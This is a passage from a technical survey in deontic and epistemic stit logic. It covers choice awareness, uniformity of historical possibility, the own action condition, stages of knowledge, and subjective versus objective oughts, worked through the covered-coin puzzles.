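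The assumption also applies to later choices. If α can choose an action after some sequence of everyone's joint actions, it knows that it can. Histories in the models never end, so α always chooses something after any sequence that can occur. α therefore knows, of every sequence that can occur, that it can occur. This gives α knowledge of the other agents' abilities as well as its own. For example, John must know from the start that Ann is able to hide his pills. Restricting the assumption to the present choice avoids this.

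Bonnet and colleagues' basic knowledge operator represents what α knows regardless of which option it chooses, so it lacks choice awareness when α has more than one option. They define another operator in the same logic for what α knows given its actual choice, and this one has choice awareness.

Engesser and Ciabattoni get a similar effect without an axiom. They list the possible decisions in the description of the decision problem and use the same list for both the best decision given the agent's beliefs and the best decision given the facts.

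### Plans an agent can follow

Work on strategies provided the reason for requiring that agents have the same options in situations they cannot distinguish. In 2002 Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge proposed Alternating-time Temporal Epistemic Logic (ATEL), which combines knowledge with what agents can bring about over time. Herzig and Troquard illustrate the problem with ATEL using the blind agent at a light switch. In ATEL, the agent knows it has a strategy to ensure light, which is to toggle the switch if the light is off and do nothing if it is on. But the agent cannot follow this strategy, because it doesn't know whether the light is on.

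A strategy is uniform if, whenever it prescribes a type of action at one moment, it prescribes the same type at every moment the agent cannot distinguish from that one. For the covered coin, "bet heads" is a uniform strategy, but "bet on whichever side is up" is not.

Uniform strategies are still allowed to depend on the facts, as long as the agent finds them out in time. In another of Herzig and Troquard's examples, the blind agent enters the room and can toggle the switch, do nothing, or touch the bulb. Touching the bulb tells it whether the light is on. It can then follow this plan:

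1. Enter the room.
2. Touch the bulb.
3. Toggle the switch if the light is off, and otherwise do nothing.

The last step prescribes different actions in different situations, but by then the agent can tell the situations apart. The plan is uniform, and the agent knows that following it will produce light.

Uniformity only makes sense if the prescribed action is open in every situation it covers. If α could not tell m from n but could bet heads only at m, α could not follow the prescription "bet heads" at n. Herzig and Troquard therefore assume that two moments are indistinguishable for an agent only if every choice open at one has a choice of the same type open at the other. They infer that each agent knows which choices are open to it, and note that earlier authors made the same assumption.

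The bomb squad example in *Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings* satisfies this assumption. Ethan may have activated both fail-safes, only Luther's, only Benji's, or neither, and Luther cannot tell these four situations apart. In each, Luther can cut the red wire or the green one. "Cut red" and "cut green" are uniform, but "cut red if the fail-safe is on, and otherwise green" isn't, so Luther can't use it even though he knows the rule.

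Sharing knowledge can make an unusable plan usable. For example, a second agent might see that the light is off but be unable to reach the switch. Neither agent can knowingly turn on the light alone. Herzig and Troquard take a group's information set to be the overlap of its members' sets. Here the overlap excludes the situation in which the light is already on, so the two agents can knowingly turn it on together by having the blind agent toggle the switch. Sharing knowledge doesn't help two blind agents who each have a switch for a lamp that is on only when the switches are in the same position.

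### Stating the condition without naming options

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen object to requiring that the same action types be available at indistinguishable moments, because no finite set of axioms captures this requirement in Horty and Pacuit's logic. Each action type needs its own constant, so the logic needs a separate axiom ◇does(a) → K_α ◇does(a) for every type a.

The problem is that the axiom for betting heads doesn't yield the one for betting tails by substitution. The schema □φ → [α]φ also has infinitely many instances, but they all follow from a single formula by substitution. Replacing does(a) with an arbitrary formula doesn't help, because ◇φ → K_α ◇φ would imply that α knows which side of the covered coin is up. At m1, ◇*heads* is true, so α would have to know that it is, and this rules out m2.

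The objection matters little when an application has a fixed list of options. The covered coin, for example, needs three axioms of this kind. The objection is more serious when the number of types is unlimited, although Ramírez Abarca and Broersen leave open whether a finite set of axioms would be enough if the language could also refer to types directly.

Their own solution does without types. It uses the axiom

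◇K_α φ → K_α ◇φ,

which they call uniformity of historical possibility. If α could act so as to know that φ, then α already knows that φ is possible. The corresponding condition on models is:

if m/h ∼_α m′/h′, then for every history g through m there is a history g′ through m′ such that m/g ∼_α m′/g′.

In other words, if α cannot distinguish two moments while doing one thing, then everything it might do at the first moment has an indistinguishable counterpart at the second. The covered coin with three information sets satisfies this condition because each index at m1 has such a counterpart at m2.

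The proof that the axiom holds under this condition is short:

1. Suppose ◇K_α φ is true at m/h. Then K_α φ is true at m/g for some history g through m.
2. Take any index m′/h′ that α cannot distinguish from m/h.
3. By the condition, there is a history g′ through m′ with m/g ∼_α m′/g′.
4. Since K_α φ is true at m/g, φ is true at m′/g′, and so ◇φ is true at m′/h′.
5. m′/h′ was an arbitrary index in α's information set at m/h, so K_α ◇φ is true at m/h.

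Conversely, the axiom can fail in any model structure that violates the condition, so it captures the condition exactly. Suppose that m/h ∼_α m′/h′ but α can distinguish some m/g from every index at m′. Let p be true at exactly the indices α cannot distinguish from m/g. Then K_α p is true at m/g, so ◇K_α p is true at m/h. But p is false on every history through m′, so α at m/h does not know that p is possible.

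Herzig and Troquard had already used a condition that is equivalent to the one above when ∼_α is an equivalence relation. In their logic, moving to another history through the same moment and then to an indistinguishable index leads to the same indices as taking the two steps in the opposite order. The matching axiom, with K_α in place of their operator for knowingly ensuring something, is □K_α φ ↔ K_α □φ, which means that α knows φ whatever it does if and only if α knows that φ is settled.

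The new axiom doesn't mention options, so it cannot replace the axioms for types by itself. Suppose α can take a or b at m but only a at n, and put all three indices into one information set. Every index then has a counterpart at the other moment, so uniformity of historical possibility holds, even though α's options at the two moments differ. Adding choice awareness repairs this. If a is open, α could take it, and would then know that it was taking it, which gives

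◇does(a) → ◇K_α does(a) → K_α ◇does(a).

The first step is choice awareness, and the second is the new axiom. Since the two halves are equivalent for knowledge, α then knows exactly which options it has.

The proof above used no special properties of ∼_α, so ◇B_α φ → B_α ◇φ holds when R_α meets the same condition. Together with choice awareness, this axiom implies that α overlooks none of its open options. Unlike with knowledge, though, the two axioms allow α to believe it has options that it lacks. The hopeful model of the waiting room satisfies both, and in it α believes that it can leave a locked room.

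In another respect, the new axiom requires more than choice-set preservation does. Suppose α can lift the cup or leave it alone, and sees the coin as it lifts the cup. Its options are the same whichever side is up, and it knows which option it is taking. When α leaves the cup alone at m1, ◇K_α *heads* is true, because α would see that the coin is heads up if it lifted the cup. But K_α ◇*heads* is false, because for all α knows the coin is tails up, and then heads is no longer possible. The axiom fails because one of α's actions would reveal something that the other wouldn't.

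Herzig and Troquard's treatment of the light bulb suggests a way around this. Their blind agent learns whether the light is on only at the moment after it touches the bulb. If α likewise sees the coin only at the next moment, it cannot yet tell lifting the cup at m1 from lifting it at m2, and the axiom holds again. Uniformity of historical possibility therefore suits models in which agents learn from their actions afterwards, but is too strong for models in which they learn while acting.

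## Knowing only what one brings about

Choice awareness and choice-set preservation require an agent to know certain things. The own action condition instead limits what it can know:

K_α φ → [α]φ.

Under this axiom, if α knows that φ, then the option α is taking guarantees φ. The axiom's name is slightly misleading, because the axiom doesn't require α to know anything about its own action. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen chose the name because agents that satisfy the axiom know no more than what they perform.

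Under the Chellas stit, every settled fact counts as guaranteed, so the axiom restricts only what α knows about matters that are still open. For example, α can know that Paris is in France even though it did nothing to put Paris there. Under the deliberative stit, the axiom would prevent α from knowing any settled fact.

### Information sets as unions of cells

The corresponding condition on models is:

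if m/h ∼_α m′/h′, then m/g ∼_α m′/h′ for every history g in the same choice cell of α as h.

α cannot tell an index from itself, so α cannot tell apart any two indices in the same cell. An information set that contains one index from a cell therefore contains the whole cell, so every information set is a union of cells.

The axiom K_α φ → [α]φ is valid on a frame exactly when α's information set at each index m/h includes α's whole cell there. If the set includes the cell, then anything true throughout the set is true throughout the cell, so the axiom holds. Conversely, suppose that some m/g lies in the same cell as m/h but α can tell the two apart. Let p be true at exactly the indices in α's information set at m/h. Then α knows p at m/h but doesn't see to it that p, because p is false at m/g.

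The covered coin in its original form satisfies the condition trivially, since each cell contains only one history. The version in which β lays the coin while α is betting is a better test. There α's cells are {h1, h4} for heads, {h2, h5} for tails and {h3, h6} for refraining, all at one moment m. Here are three ways to model what α knows:

| α's information sets at m | Own action condition | Choice awareness |
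|---|---|---|
| one set containing all six histories | holds | fails |
| {h1, h4}, {h2, h5} and {h3, h6} | holds | holds |
| six sets of one history each | fails | holds |

With a single set, α knows nothing beyond what its action guarantees, but it doesn't know which bet it is placing. With six sets, α knows which bet it is placing, but it also knows which side β is laying face up, which its bet doesn't guarantee. So neither condition implies the other, as Ramírez Abarca (2023) also points out in *Logics of Responsibility*.

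The own action condition is easy to confuse with its converse, [α]φ → K_α φ, which he calls "all-effects knowledge". The converse would put every information set inside a cell, and it is equivalent to [α]φ → K_α [α]φ, the formula that was too strong for the covered coin. If both conditions held, every information set would be exactly one cell, and knowing something would be the same as seeing to it.

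### Beliefs can go further

Replacing K_α with B_α does not give a sensible axiom. Whatever α sees to is true, so B_α φ → [α]φ would make all of α's beliefs true. The condition that the indices compatible with α's beliefs form a union of cells corresponds to a different axiom:

B_α φ → B_α [α]φ.

The same formula with the knowledge operator K_α is equivalent to the own action condition. The belief version is implausible, because someone who expects a coin to land heads doesn't normally believe that betting on heads will make it land that way.

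Ramírez Abarca and Broersen apply the own action condition to knowledge but not to belief. The probabilities that define belief in their logic can be concentrated on part of a cell. When α bets heads in the simultaneous version, it cannot distinguish h1 from h4, but it may assign probability 1 to h1. It then believes that β is laying heads, but doesn't know this even if it is right.

### What others are choosing

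The most striking consequence of the own action condition concerns other agents. It depends on a fact about agency alone, which is that for two different agents α and β,

[α][β]φ → □φ.

α can see to it that β sees to something only if that thing is settled. The proof uses the independence of agents:

1. Suppose [α][β]φ is true at m/h, and let g be any history through m.
2. By independence, α's cell containing h and β's cell containing g have some history k in common.
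3. Since k is in α's cell, [β]φ is true at m/k.
4. Since g is in the same cell of β as k, φ is true at m/g.
5. g was an arbitrary history through m, so □φ is true at m/h.

The proof also works for more than two agents. Lorini (2013), in *Temporal STIT logic and its application to normative reasoning*, states independence for any finite number of agents, and in step 2 the other agents may take any of their options.

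Adding the own action condition gives

K_α [β]φ → [α][β]φ → □φ.

So α can know that β is seeing to something only if that thing was going to hold whatever anyone did. Let does_β(b) mean that β takes option b. Whenever β takes b, does_β(b) holds throughout β's cell, so β also sees to it that does_β(b) holds. If α knows that β is taking b, then it is settled that β takes b, so β has no other option.

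α also can't rule out any of β's options. If β isn't taking b, that too is true throughout β's cell, so α can know it only if b was never open to β. So while placing its bet, α must consider it possible that β is laying heads and possible that β is laying tails.

The own action condition is a severe restriction for game theory, where players often rule out choices that would be irrational for their opponents. Under the condition, a player can believe that an opponent will avoid an irrational choice, but cannot know this while the opponent is still able to make that choice.

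If β also satisfies the condition, the restriction extends to what α knows about β's knowledge:

K_α K_β φ → [α][β]φ → □φ.

While α and β are choosing, α can know that β knows a fact only if that fact is settled. Common knowledge is therefore also limited to settled facts.

### Knowing more than one brings about

People often seem to know things that are neither settled nor guaranteed by what they are doing. Someone on a platform may know that the nine o'clock train will leave, although the driver could still refuse to start it. If β lays the coin in full view while α is betting, α seems to know which side is up. Ramírez Abarca makes the same objection with the bomb squad example. We may want to say that Luther knows which wire Benji is cutting as he cuts his own. Luther must then be able to distinguish two histories on which he cuts the same wire and Benji cuts different ones. The own action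 condition rules this out because both histories lie in a single cell of Luther's.

One possible defence is that α sees β's move only after β has made it. On this view the two choices weren't simultaneous, and the model should contain two moments. By the second, β's choice is settled and α can know it. This works well for observation, since a short delay between an event and seeing it is realistic, but it doesn't help with prediction. The person on the platform hasn't seen the train leave, and so can have only a well-founded belief.

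*Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings* instead drops the own action condition for K_α and applies the limit only at one stage of choosing. Game theorists distinguish knowledge before the choice (*ex ante*), during it (*ex interim*), and after everyone's choice has been disclosed (*ex post*). The paper builds all three from a single operator K_α, which by itself belongs to none of them.

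### Before, during and after the choice

Logicians have defined these stages in different ways. Lorini, Longin and Mayor (2014), in *A logical analysis of responsibility attribution*, use a separate knowledge operator for each stage. According to Ramírez Abarca, their semantics starts with one set of worlds for the *ex ante* stage and narrows it as choices become known. Horty and Pacuit's models cover only the first two stages. Ramírez Abarca's own definitions, which match those in the 2019 paper, use three further operators: X for "at the next moment on this history", Y for "at the previous moment", and [Ags] for what the choices of all agents together guarantee.

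| Stage | Lorini, Longin and Mayor: α knows φ if φ is true at | Horty and Pacuit | Ramírez Abarca |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ex ante* | every world in α's basic information set | K_α φ, with knowledge that distinguishes only moments | □K_α □Xφ |
| *Ex interim* | those of these worlds where α makes its actual choice | [α kstit]φ | K_α [α]Xφ |
| *Ex post* | those of these worlds where all agents make their actual choices | none | X K_α Y [Ags]Xφ |

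In the last column's formula for *ex ante* knowledge, the inner □ means that what α knows about the next moment doesn't depend on anyone's present choice, and the outer □ means that α would know it whatever anyone chose. α has *ex interim* knowledge of φ if it knows that its own action guarantees φ at the next moment. It has *ex post* knowledge of φ if, at the next moment, it knows that everyone's choices together guaranteed φ.

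In the simultaneous version of the coin example, α bets heads and β lays heads at h1. Suppose the cup comes off at the next moment, and α's information sets while betting are {h1, h4}, {h2, h5} and {h3, h6}.

*Ex ante*, α must allow for all six histories. It knows that the coin will lie heads up or tails up, but it doesn't know which, or what it will bet. Ramírez Abarca's two boxes guarantee this result. Lorini, Longin and Mayor's logic gives it only if α's basic information set contains all six histories, which their logic doesn't require. If the basic sets separated the three bets, α would know "ex ante" that it is betting heads, but would not have known this if it had bet tails. Ramírez Abarca objects that such knowledge depends on α's choice and so isn't properly *ex ante*.

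*Ex interim*, only h1 and h4 remain. On all three approaches, α knows it is betting heads but not whether it will win. The approaches differ on whether α has to know its own bet. Lorini, Longin and Mayor's *ex interim* operator builds in choice awareness, as does Horty and Pacuit's [α kstit]. Ramírez Abarca's doesn't. If all six histories formed one information set, α would not know *ex interim* that it was betting heads. He wants to allow for this because an agent might have an excuse if it could not tell which of two actions it was performing. In his example, Ethan activates one of the two fail-safes but cannot tell which bomb it belongs to.

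*Ex post*, α learns that β laid heads and that it has won. For Lorini, Longin and Mayor this follows immediately, because h1 is the only history on which both agents make their actual choices. For Ramírez Abarca it depends on what α can distinguish at the next moment. If the cup stays on and nobody tells α what β did, α still can't distinguish h1 from h4, so it doesn't know *ex post* that it has won. Learning everyone's choices may not be enough either. After the explosion, Benji knows that he and Luther both cut the red wire, but he still doesn't know whose bomb went off.

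In the original version of the coin example, α's bet on heads guarantees a win at m1, but α learns this only when the cup comes off. Ramírez Abarca's definitions allow this, but in Lorini, Longin and Mayor's logic, an agent that knows *ex post* that it saw to something must already have known it *ex interim*. This is hard to accept, since people often find out what they have done only from the result.

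In Ramírez Abarca's logic, knowledge at each stage carries over to the next. If α has *ex ante* knowledge of φ, it knows that φ will hold whatever anyone does, so it knows that its own action guarantees φ. If its own action guarantees φ, then so do everyone's choices together. α still knows this at the next moment, because the models require agents not to forget. If α can tell two indices apart, it can also tell apart the indices that follow them.

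### How far the reply goes

With this division, K_α itself is unlimited, so Luther can know which wire Benji is cutting. *Ex interim* knowledge is still limited, but by definition. If α knows that its own action guarantees φ, then its action guarantees φ, because knowledge is true. The result about other agents also survives at this stage:

K_α [α][β]Xφ → [α][β]Xφ → □Xφ.

This time the proof uses only axiom T and independence. Ramírez Abarca sees the result as an advantage over an earlier proposal by Hein Duijf, who treated everything an agent knows while acting as *ex interim* knowledge. Duijf's agents can know *ex interim* what another agent is doing, even though this depends on that agent's choice.

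The reply leaves one awkward case. Suppose α sees β's hand while placing its bet, so that each of the six histories forms its own information set. At h1 α already knows that β is laying heads. This counts as *ex post* knowledge, since α will still have it at the next moment, but not as *ex ante* knowledge, because it depends on β's choice, or as *ex interim* knowledge, because α's bet doesn't guarantee it. An agent that learns the same thing only when the cup comes off also has *ex post* knowledge of it. The three stages therefore can't distinguish an agent that knew in time from one that found out too late, although the difference could matter a great deal for blame. K_α alone does distinguish them.

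Ramírez Abarca and Broersen again required the own action condition in their 2021 logic of belief and obligation. This is compatible with their earlier criticism if K_α in the later logic stands only for *ex interim* knowledge. The condition makes K_α φ equivalent to K_α [α]φ, so α knows only what it knows its action guarantees. Such a logic can describe what an agent knows as it acts, but it cannot represent anything else the agent may have noticed about the others.

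### The three conditions together

In the following table, all three conditions concern knowledge:

| Condition | Axiom | Condition on models | What an information set looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same option taken (choice awareness) | does(a) → K_α does(a) | α takes the same option at any two indices it cannot tell apart | α takes one and the same option throughout |
| Same options open (choice-set preservation) | ◇does(a) → K_α ◇does(a) | α has the same choice set at any two indices it cannot tell apart | all its moments offer α the same options |
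| Union of cells (own action condition) | K_α φ → [α]φ | α cannot tell apart any two indices in the same choice cell | it contains every cell it overlaps |

Together they imply that every information set is built from one option a and a collection of moments that all offer α the same choice set. The information set contains the whole cell of a at each of these moments and nothing else. With the original coin, for example, the set {m1/h1, m2/h4} consists of betting heads at m1 and betting heads at m2.

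It follows that if α takes a, it knows φ exactly when a guarantees φ at every moment in this collection. This is very close to the truth condition for Horty and Pacuit's [α kstit]φ, but it applies to ordinary knowledge. α knows which option it is taking and which others it could take instead, and it knows whatever its option would guarantee in all the situations it cannot rule out. It cannot rule out any choice that another agent could be making in those situations.

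The three conditions don't guarantee that the collection of moments is the same for every option. In the earlier example, α sees the coin only if it lifts the cup, so it can tell m1 from m2 under one option but not the other, yet all three conditions hold. Uniformity of historical possibility, the axiom ◇K_α φ → K_α ◇φ, rules out such cases.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen use only this axiom and the own action condition to express that indistinguishable situations offer the same actions. The own action condition ensures that whole cells correspond to whole cells, so α can't confuse only part of one action with part of another. But the two axioms permit a single information set for the original coin, so choice awareness is needed to distinguish the bets. With choice awareness added, α faces the same list of possible moments whichever option it considers, and can compare its options moment by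 moment.

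## Obligations relative to what an agent knows

Horty's objective ought depends only on the facts, so an agent α can have an obligation that it has no way of knowingly meeting. In 2019 Horty published three puzzles about the covered coin based on this problem. The solutions rank α's options by what α knows. The introspection axioms matter here because the ranking gives sensible results only if α can tell its options apart and compare them in every situation it might be in.

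### Three bets

In each puzzle β lays the coin and covers it, and α then bets heads, bets tails or refrains. A correct bet pays €10 and a wrong one pays nothing. The puzzles differ only in what α gets for refraining. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen give these payoffs:

| α's option | Coin heads up (m1) | Coin tails up (m2) |
|---|---|---|
| Bet heads | 10 | 0 |
| Bet tails | 0 | 10 |
| Refrain, puzzle 1 | 5 | 5 |
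| Refrain, puzzle 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Refrain, puzzle 3 | 0 | 0 |

To apply the objective ought we need an exact definition of "best". Let L and L′ be two of α's choice cells at the same moment. Then

L ⪯ L′ if and only if Value(h) ≤ Value(h′) for every h in L and every h′ in L′.

L′ beats L if L ⪯ L′ but not L′ ⪯ L. An option is optimal if no other option beats it, and α objectively ought to see to whatever every one of its optimal options guarantees. Each cell in the coin model holds one history, so comparing options there just means comparing payoffs.

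In puzzle 1, the only optimal option at m1 is to bet heads, and the only optimal option at m2 is to bet tails. Both are gambles, so ⊙[α]*gamble* is true at all six indices, and α knows that it ought to gamble. That is bad advice for someone who can't see the coin, since refraining guarantees €5 and a bet may win nothing.

Ramírez Abarca observes that the miners paradox is puzzle 1 with a 9 in place of the 5. Ten miners are together in one of two shafts of a flooding mine, and the rescuer doesn't know which. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one saves nobody, and blocking neither saves nine. On the objective reading, the rescuer knows that she ought to block a shaft.

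In puzzle 2, α should refrain, because refraining pays as much as a winning bet without the risk of losing. But betting heads is as good as refraining at m1, and betting tails is as good at m2. Since each moment has an optimal option other than refraining, α has no objective obligation to refrain, and therefore none that it knows about.

In puzzle 3, the correct bet is again the only optimal option at each moment, so α knows that it ought to win. This knowledge is useless to α because α cannot knowingly win (◇K_α [α]*win* is false everywhere).

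### Ranking kinds of action

Horty and Pacuit had introduced action types to analyse ability, and Horty's own solution extends them to obligation. The label "bet heads" applies at both moments, so one can compare betting heads with refraining across all the moments α cannot tell apart.

As Ramírez Abarca presents the definition, type b is at least as good as type a if, at each of those moments, every history on which α does b is worth at least as much as every history on which α does a. A type is optimal if no other type is better than it. In Horty's epistemic sense, α ought to see to it that φ, written ⊙[α kstit]φ, if every optimal type guarantees φ at each of those moments.

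This gives the right answer to all three puzzles, using the same arithmetic as the type-free solution below. Its drawbacks are those of labels in general, which came up in the discussion of choice awareness.

### Ranking options without types

*Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types* (Broersen and Ramírez Abarca, 2018) instead keeps the objective ought and adds a subjective one. It also replaces Horty's single information set with the three sets described earlier, one for each option. It then defines the subjective ought in four steps.

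**1. Find each option's clusters.** Write m ∼_α m′ if α cannot tell some index at m from some index at m′. The epistemic cluster of a choice cell L at m′ is

cl(L, m′) = the set of histories h′ through m′ such that m/h ∼_α m′/h′ for some h in L.

In other words, it contains everything α might be doing at m′, for all it can tell, while it takes L at m. For the coin, starting from m1, the clusters are:

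| Option at m1 | Cluster at m1 | Cluster at m2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bet heads, {h1} | {h1} | {h4} |
| Bet tails, {h2} | {h2} | {h5} |
| Refrain, {h3} | {h3} | {h6} |

So the clusters match betting heads at m1 with betting heads at m2, as Horty's labels did. Under the own action condition, the cluster of L at m′ is the part of L's information set at m′.

**2. Compare the clusters.** Let

L ⪯_s L′ if and only if, at every m′ with m ∼_α m′, Value(h) ≤ Value(h′) for every h in cl(L, m′) and every h′ in cl(L′, m′).

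L′ subjectively beats L if L ⪯_s L′ holds and L′ ⪯_s L does not.

**3. Select the subjectively optimal options.** These are the ones that no other option subjectively beats.

For an agent α with finitely many options, ⊙_S[α]φ is true at m/h if and only if, for every subjectively optimal L at m and every m′ with m ∼_α m′, φ is true at m′ on every history in cl(L, m′).

### Working out the puzzles

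We write each option's payoffs as a pair, with the payoff if the coin is heads up first and the payoff if it is tails up second. One option beats another if it is at least as good in both cases and better in at least one.

In puzzle 1 the pairs are (10, 0) for betting heads, (0, 10) for betting tails and (5, 5) for refraining. Each option does worse than each of the others in one of the two positions, so none beats another and all three are optimal. Because both betting and refraining are optimal, α has no subjective obligation to gamble or to refrain.

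In puzzle 2, refraining gives (10, 10) and beats both bets. It is the only optimal option, so ⊙_S[α]¬*gamble* is true at every index and α knows that it is.

In puzzle 3, refraining gives (0, 0) and both bets beat it. The two bets are therefore optimal, so α subjectively ought to gamble. But α has no subjective obligation to win, since betting heads loses at m2 and betting tails loses at m1. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's 2019 paper lists refraining as a third optimal option. This is a mistake by their own definition, and Ramírez Abarca omits refraining in a later calculation. α has no subjective obligation to win either way, but it subjectively ought to gamble only if refraining is not optimal.

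| Puzzle | Objectively optimal at m1 | Objectively optimal at m2 | Subjectively optimal | Objective ought | Subjective ought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | tails | all three | to win | none about the bet |
| 2 | heads, refrain | tails, refrain | refrain | to get €10 | to refrain |
| 3 | heads | tails | heads, tails | to win | to gamble |

The 2018 versions of the puzzles leave out betting tails in puzzle 2 and refraining in puzzle 3. These omissions don't change whether α subjectively ought to refrain in puzzle 2 or to win in puzzle 3. But they make the objective ought in puzzle 2 look stranger, because α then has an objective obligation to refrain when the coin is tails up but not when it is heads up.

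### How the two oughts relate

Neither subjective nor objective obligation implies the other. α's obligation to refrain in puzzle 2 is only subjective, and α's obligation to win in puzzle 3 is only objective.

Objective and subjective obligations cannot contradict each other, so if α objectively ought to see to it that φ, it never subjectively ought to see to it that ¬φ. If an objectively optimal option L is not also subjectively optimal, some subjectively optimal option L′ beats it. L′ is then at least as good as L at every moment α can't rule out, including the actual one, so L′ is objectively optimal too. Either way, some option is optimal in both senses, and it can't guarantee both φ and ¬φ.

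In the mine case, the rescuer's pairs are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (9, 9), so all three options are subjectively optimal, and she has no subjective obligation to block a shaft. That avoids the worst verdict, but the usual intuition is the stronger claim that she ought to leave both shafts open. The subjective ought can't deliver this, because she objectively ought to block one of them and the two oughts never conflict. Changing the 9 to 9.99 wouldn't help, because one option ranks at least as high as another only if it is at least as good in every case. A large gain in one case therefore can't make up for a small loss in another. Weighing them takes probabilities, which Ramírez Abarca and Broersen use in their later logic based on expected utility.

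The axioms of the 2019 logic don't capture this harmony. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen prove them complete for models with two value functions, one for each ought, and concede that the second function has no philosophical basis. If the first function favours betting and the second favours refraining, α objectively ought to bet and subjectively ought not to. The axioms are true in that model too, so they can't imply that the two oughts agree. That principle holds only when both oughts use the same values.

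### When others choose at the same time

The definitions above are a simplified version. They go wrong when another agent is choosing at the same moment, as an example from Ramírez Abarca shows. Nikolai and Dolokhov each put a coin on the table, heads up or tails up, and the house pays according to the combination:

| | Dolokhov plays heads | Dolokhov plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Nikolai plays heads | 10 | 5 |
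| Nikolai plays tails | 9 | 4 |

Nikolai does better with heads whatever Dolokhov does. But his cell for heads contains a history worth 5 and his cell for tails one worth 9, so under the simple definition neither option beats the other. The full definition follows Horty's earlier work on the objective ought by comparing options separately for each combination of the other agents' choices. Heads is then better in both cases, 10 to 9 and 5 to 4. Ramírez Abarca applies this refinement to both oughts. He notes that Horty's ought based on types lacks it, and so doesn't imply that Nikolai ought to play heads.

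With this refinement, the objective ought gives the sensible verdicts in all three coin puzzles if β lays the coin while α is betting instead of beforehand: no obligation to gamble in the first, an obligation to refrain in the second, and no obligation to win in the third. There is then only one moment, and the objective ought depends on comparing α's options once for β laying heads and once for β laying tails. These are the same comparisons that the subjective ought uses across m1 and m2. Nothing has changed from α's point of view, since it couldn't see the coin in either version. The puzzles arise only because the coin is already down when α chooses, so the objective ought can depend on a fact that α doesn't know.

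Apart from this refinement, the two solutions are equivalent. Ramírez Abarca extends Duijf and colleagues' conversion of models with labels to cover obligation. Without the separate comparison for each combination of others' choices, α ought to see to it that φ in Horty's epistemic sense exactly when it subjectively ought to in the converted model. The converted model satisfies choice awareness by construction, so the type-free solution still relies on the information that the labels carried, but stores it in the knowledge relation.

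### Ought implies knowingly can

The subjective ought satisfies an epistemic version of "ought implies can":

⊙_S[α]φ → ◇K_α φ.

If α subjectively ought to see to it that φ, then it can act in such a way that it knows φ. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's proof comes down to this:

1. Suppose ⊙_S[α]φ is true at m/h, and let L be a subjectively optimal option at m.
2. Take any history g in L and any index m′/g′ that α cannot tell apart from m/g.
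3. Then g′ is in the cluster of L at m′, so φ is true at m′/g′.
4. So K_α φ is true at m/g, and ◇K_α φ is true at m/h.

The proof assumes only that α has at least one subjectively optimal option. Under the own action condition, α knowingly sees to whatever it knows, which strengthens the conclusion to ◇K_α [α]φ. This is why α can't have a subjective obligation to win in puzzle 3, where it can't knowingly win.

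Under a related principle, ⊙_S[α]φ → ⊙_S[α]K_α φ, if α subjectively ought to see to it that φ, then α also subjectively ought to see to it that it knows φ, so bringing about φ by luck is not enough.

α also knows its subjective obligations:

⊙_S[α]φ → K_α □⊙_S[α]φ.

An agent α has the same obligations at moments m and m′ if α cannot rule out m′ at m. This result requires both uniformity of historical possibility and the own action condition. Together, they give every option at m′ a counterpart at m in the same information set. An option and its counterpart have the same clusters everywhere, so the ranking of options, which determines α's obligations, is the same at both moments.

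The □ in this principle matters for deliberation, because α needs to know what it ought to do before it chooses. With the □, α knows its obligations whichever option it takes, so its knowledge of them is *ex ante*. In puzzle 2, for example, α knows that it ought to refrain even while betting heads.

### Other meanings of "can"

van Berkel and Lyon collected ten readings of "ought implies can" from the philosophical literature. Leaving aside some adjustments to the definition of obligation, each says that if α ought to see to it that φ, then the formula in the right-hand column holds.

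| What the obligation implies | Formula |
|---|---|
| Logical possibility | ¬⊙[α]¬φ |
| Actual possibility | ◇φ |
| Ability | ◇[α]φ |
| Violability | ◇¬φ |
| Refrainability | ◇[α]¬[α]φ |
| Opportunity | ◇φ ∧ ◇¬φ |
| Ability and opportunity | ◇[α]φ ∧ ◇φ ∧ ◇¬φ |
| Control | ◇[α]φ ∧ ◇[α]¬φ |
| That φ ought to be possible | ⊙[α]◇φ |
| That α ought to be able to see to φ | ⊙[α]◇[α]φ |

Horty's objective ought satisfies the ability reading. Van Berkel and Lyon mention that some philosophers understand ability as know-how, but their formula requires only that one of the agent's choices guarantee the result.

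All ten formulas are true at m1, so none of them captures what is wrong in puzzle 3. Even the control reading, which van Berkel and Lyon suggest may be too strong, is satisfied, because α can guarantee a win by betting heads and a loss by betting tails. Only the epistemic reading, ◇K_α [α]*win*, is false. The epistemic reading implies the ability reading, because whatever α could knowingly see to, α could see to. But it neither implies the control reading nor follows from it. For instance, α can knowingly see to a tautology without having any control over whether it is true.

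The subjective ought does not satisfy the violability reading. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's axioms include K_α □φ → ⊙_S[α]φ, so α subjectively ought to see to everything it knows is settled, such as that the coin lies heads up or tails up. Van Berkel and Lyon deal with the corresponding problem for their own operator by adding ◇¬φ to its definition, so that only violable obligations count.

Adding the condition ◇¬φ causes a problem for the subjective ought. In puzzle 2, α subjectively ought to see to it that "α refrains or the coin is tails up", because this is true at both moments if α refrains. At m1 α can make it false by betting, but at m2 it is true whatever α does. So α would have a violable obligation at m1 but not at m2, and couldn't know whether it had one. Adding K_α ◇¬φ instead avoids the problem, since α then knows whether the extra condition holds.

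### Without choice awareness

The published proofs rely on the own action condition and on uniformity of historical possibility, and never single out choice awareness. The calculations from here on remove one assumption at a time and are the author's own.

If all six indices in puzzle 2 are in one information set, both of the published conditions still hold, and so do all the axioms. But every option now has the same clusters, {h1, h2, h3} at m1 and {h4, h5, h6} at m2. One option is at least as good as another at m1 only if every value in the other's cluster is at most every value in its own. Both clusters have the values 10, 0 and 10, and 10 is not at most 0, so no option is at least as good as any other, or even as itself. Since no option is better than another, all three are optimal and the obligation to refrain disappears.

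Almost every subjective obligation disappears. Each option's clusters contain all six histories, so α subjectively ought to see to φ only if φ is true at all six indices, that is, only if α already knows φ to be settled. If we added a fourth option, paying a fine of €100 for nothing, and put its indices into the same information set, α would have no subjective obligation to avoid it.

α still has no obligation to gamble in puzzle 1, which is the sensible verdict, but only because α has hardly any obligations at all. In puzzle 3, the sensible verdict no longer holds, since α no longer has to place a bet.

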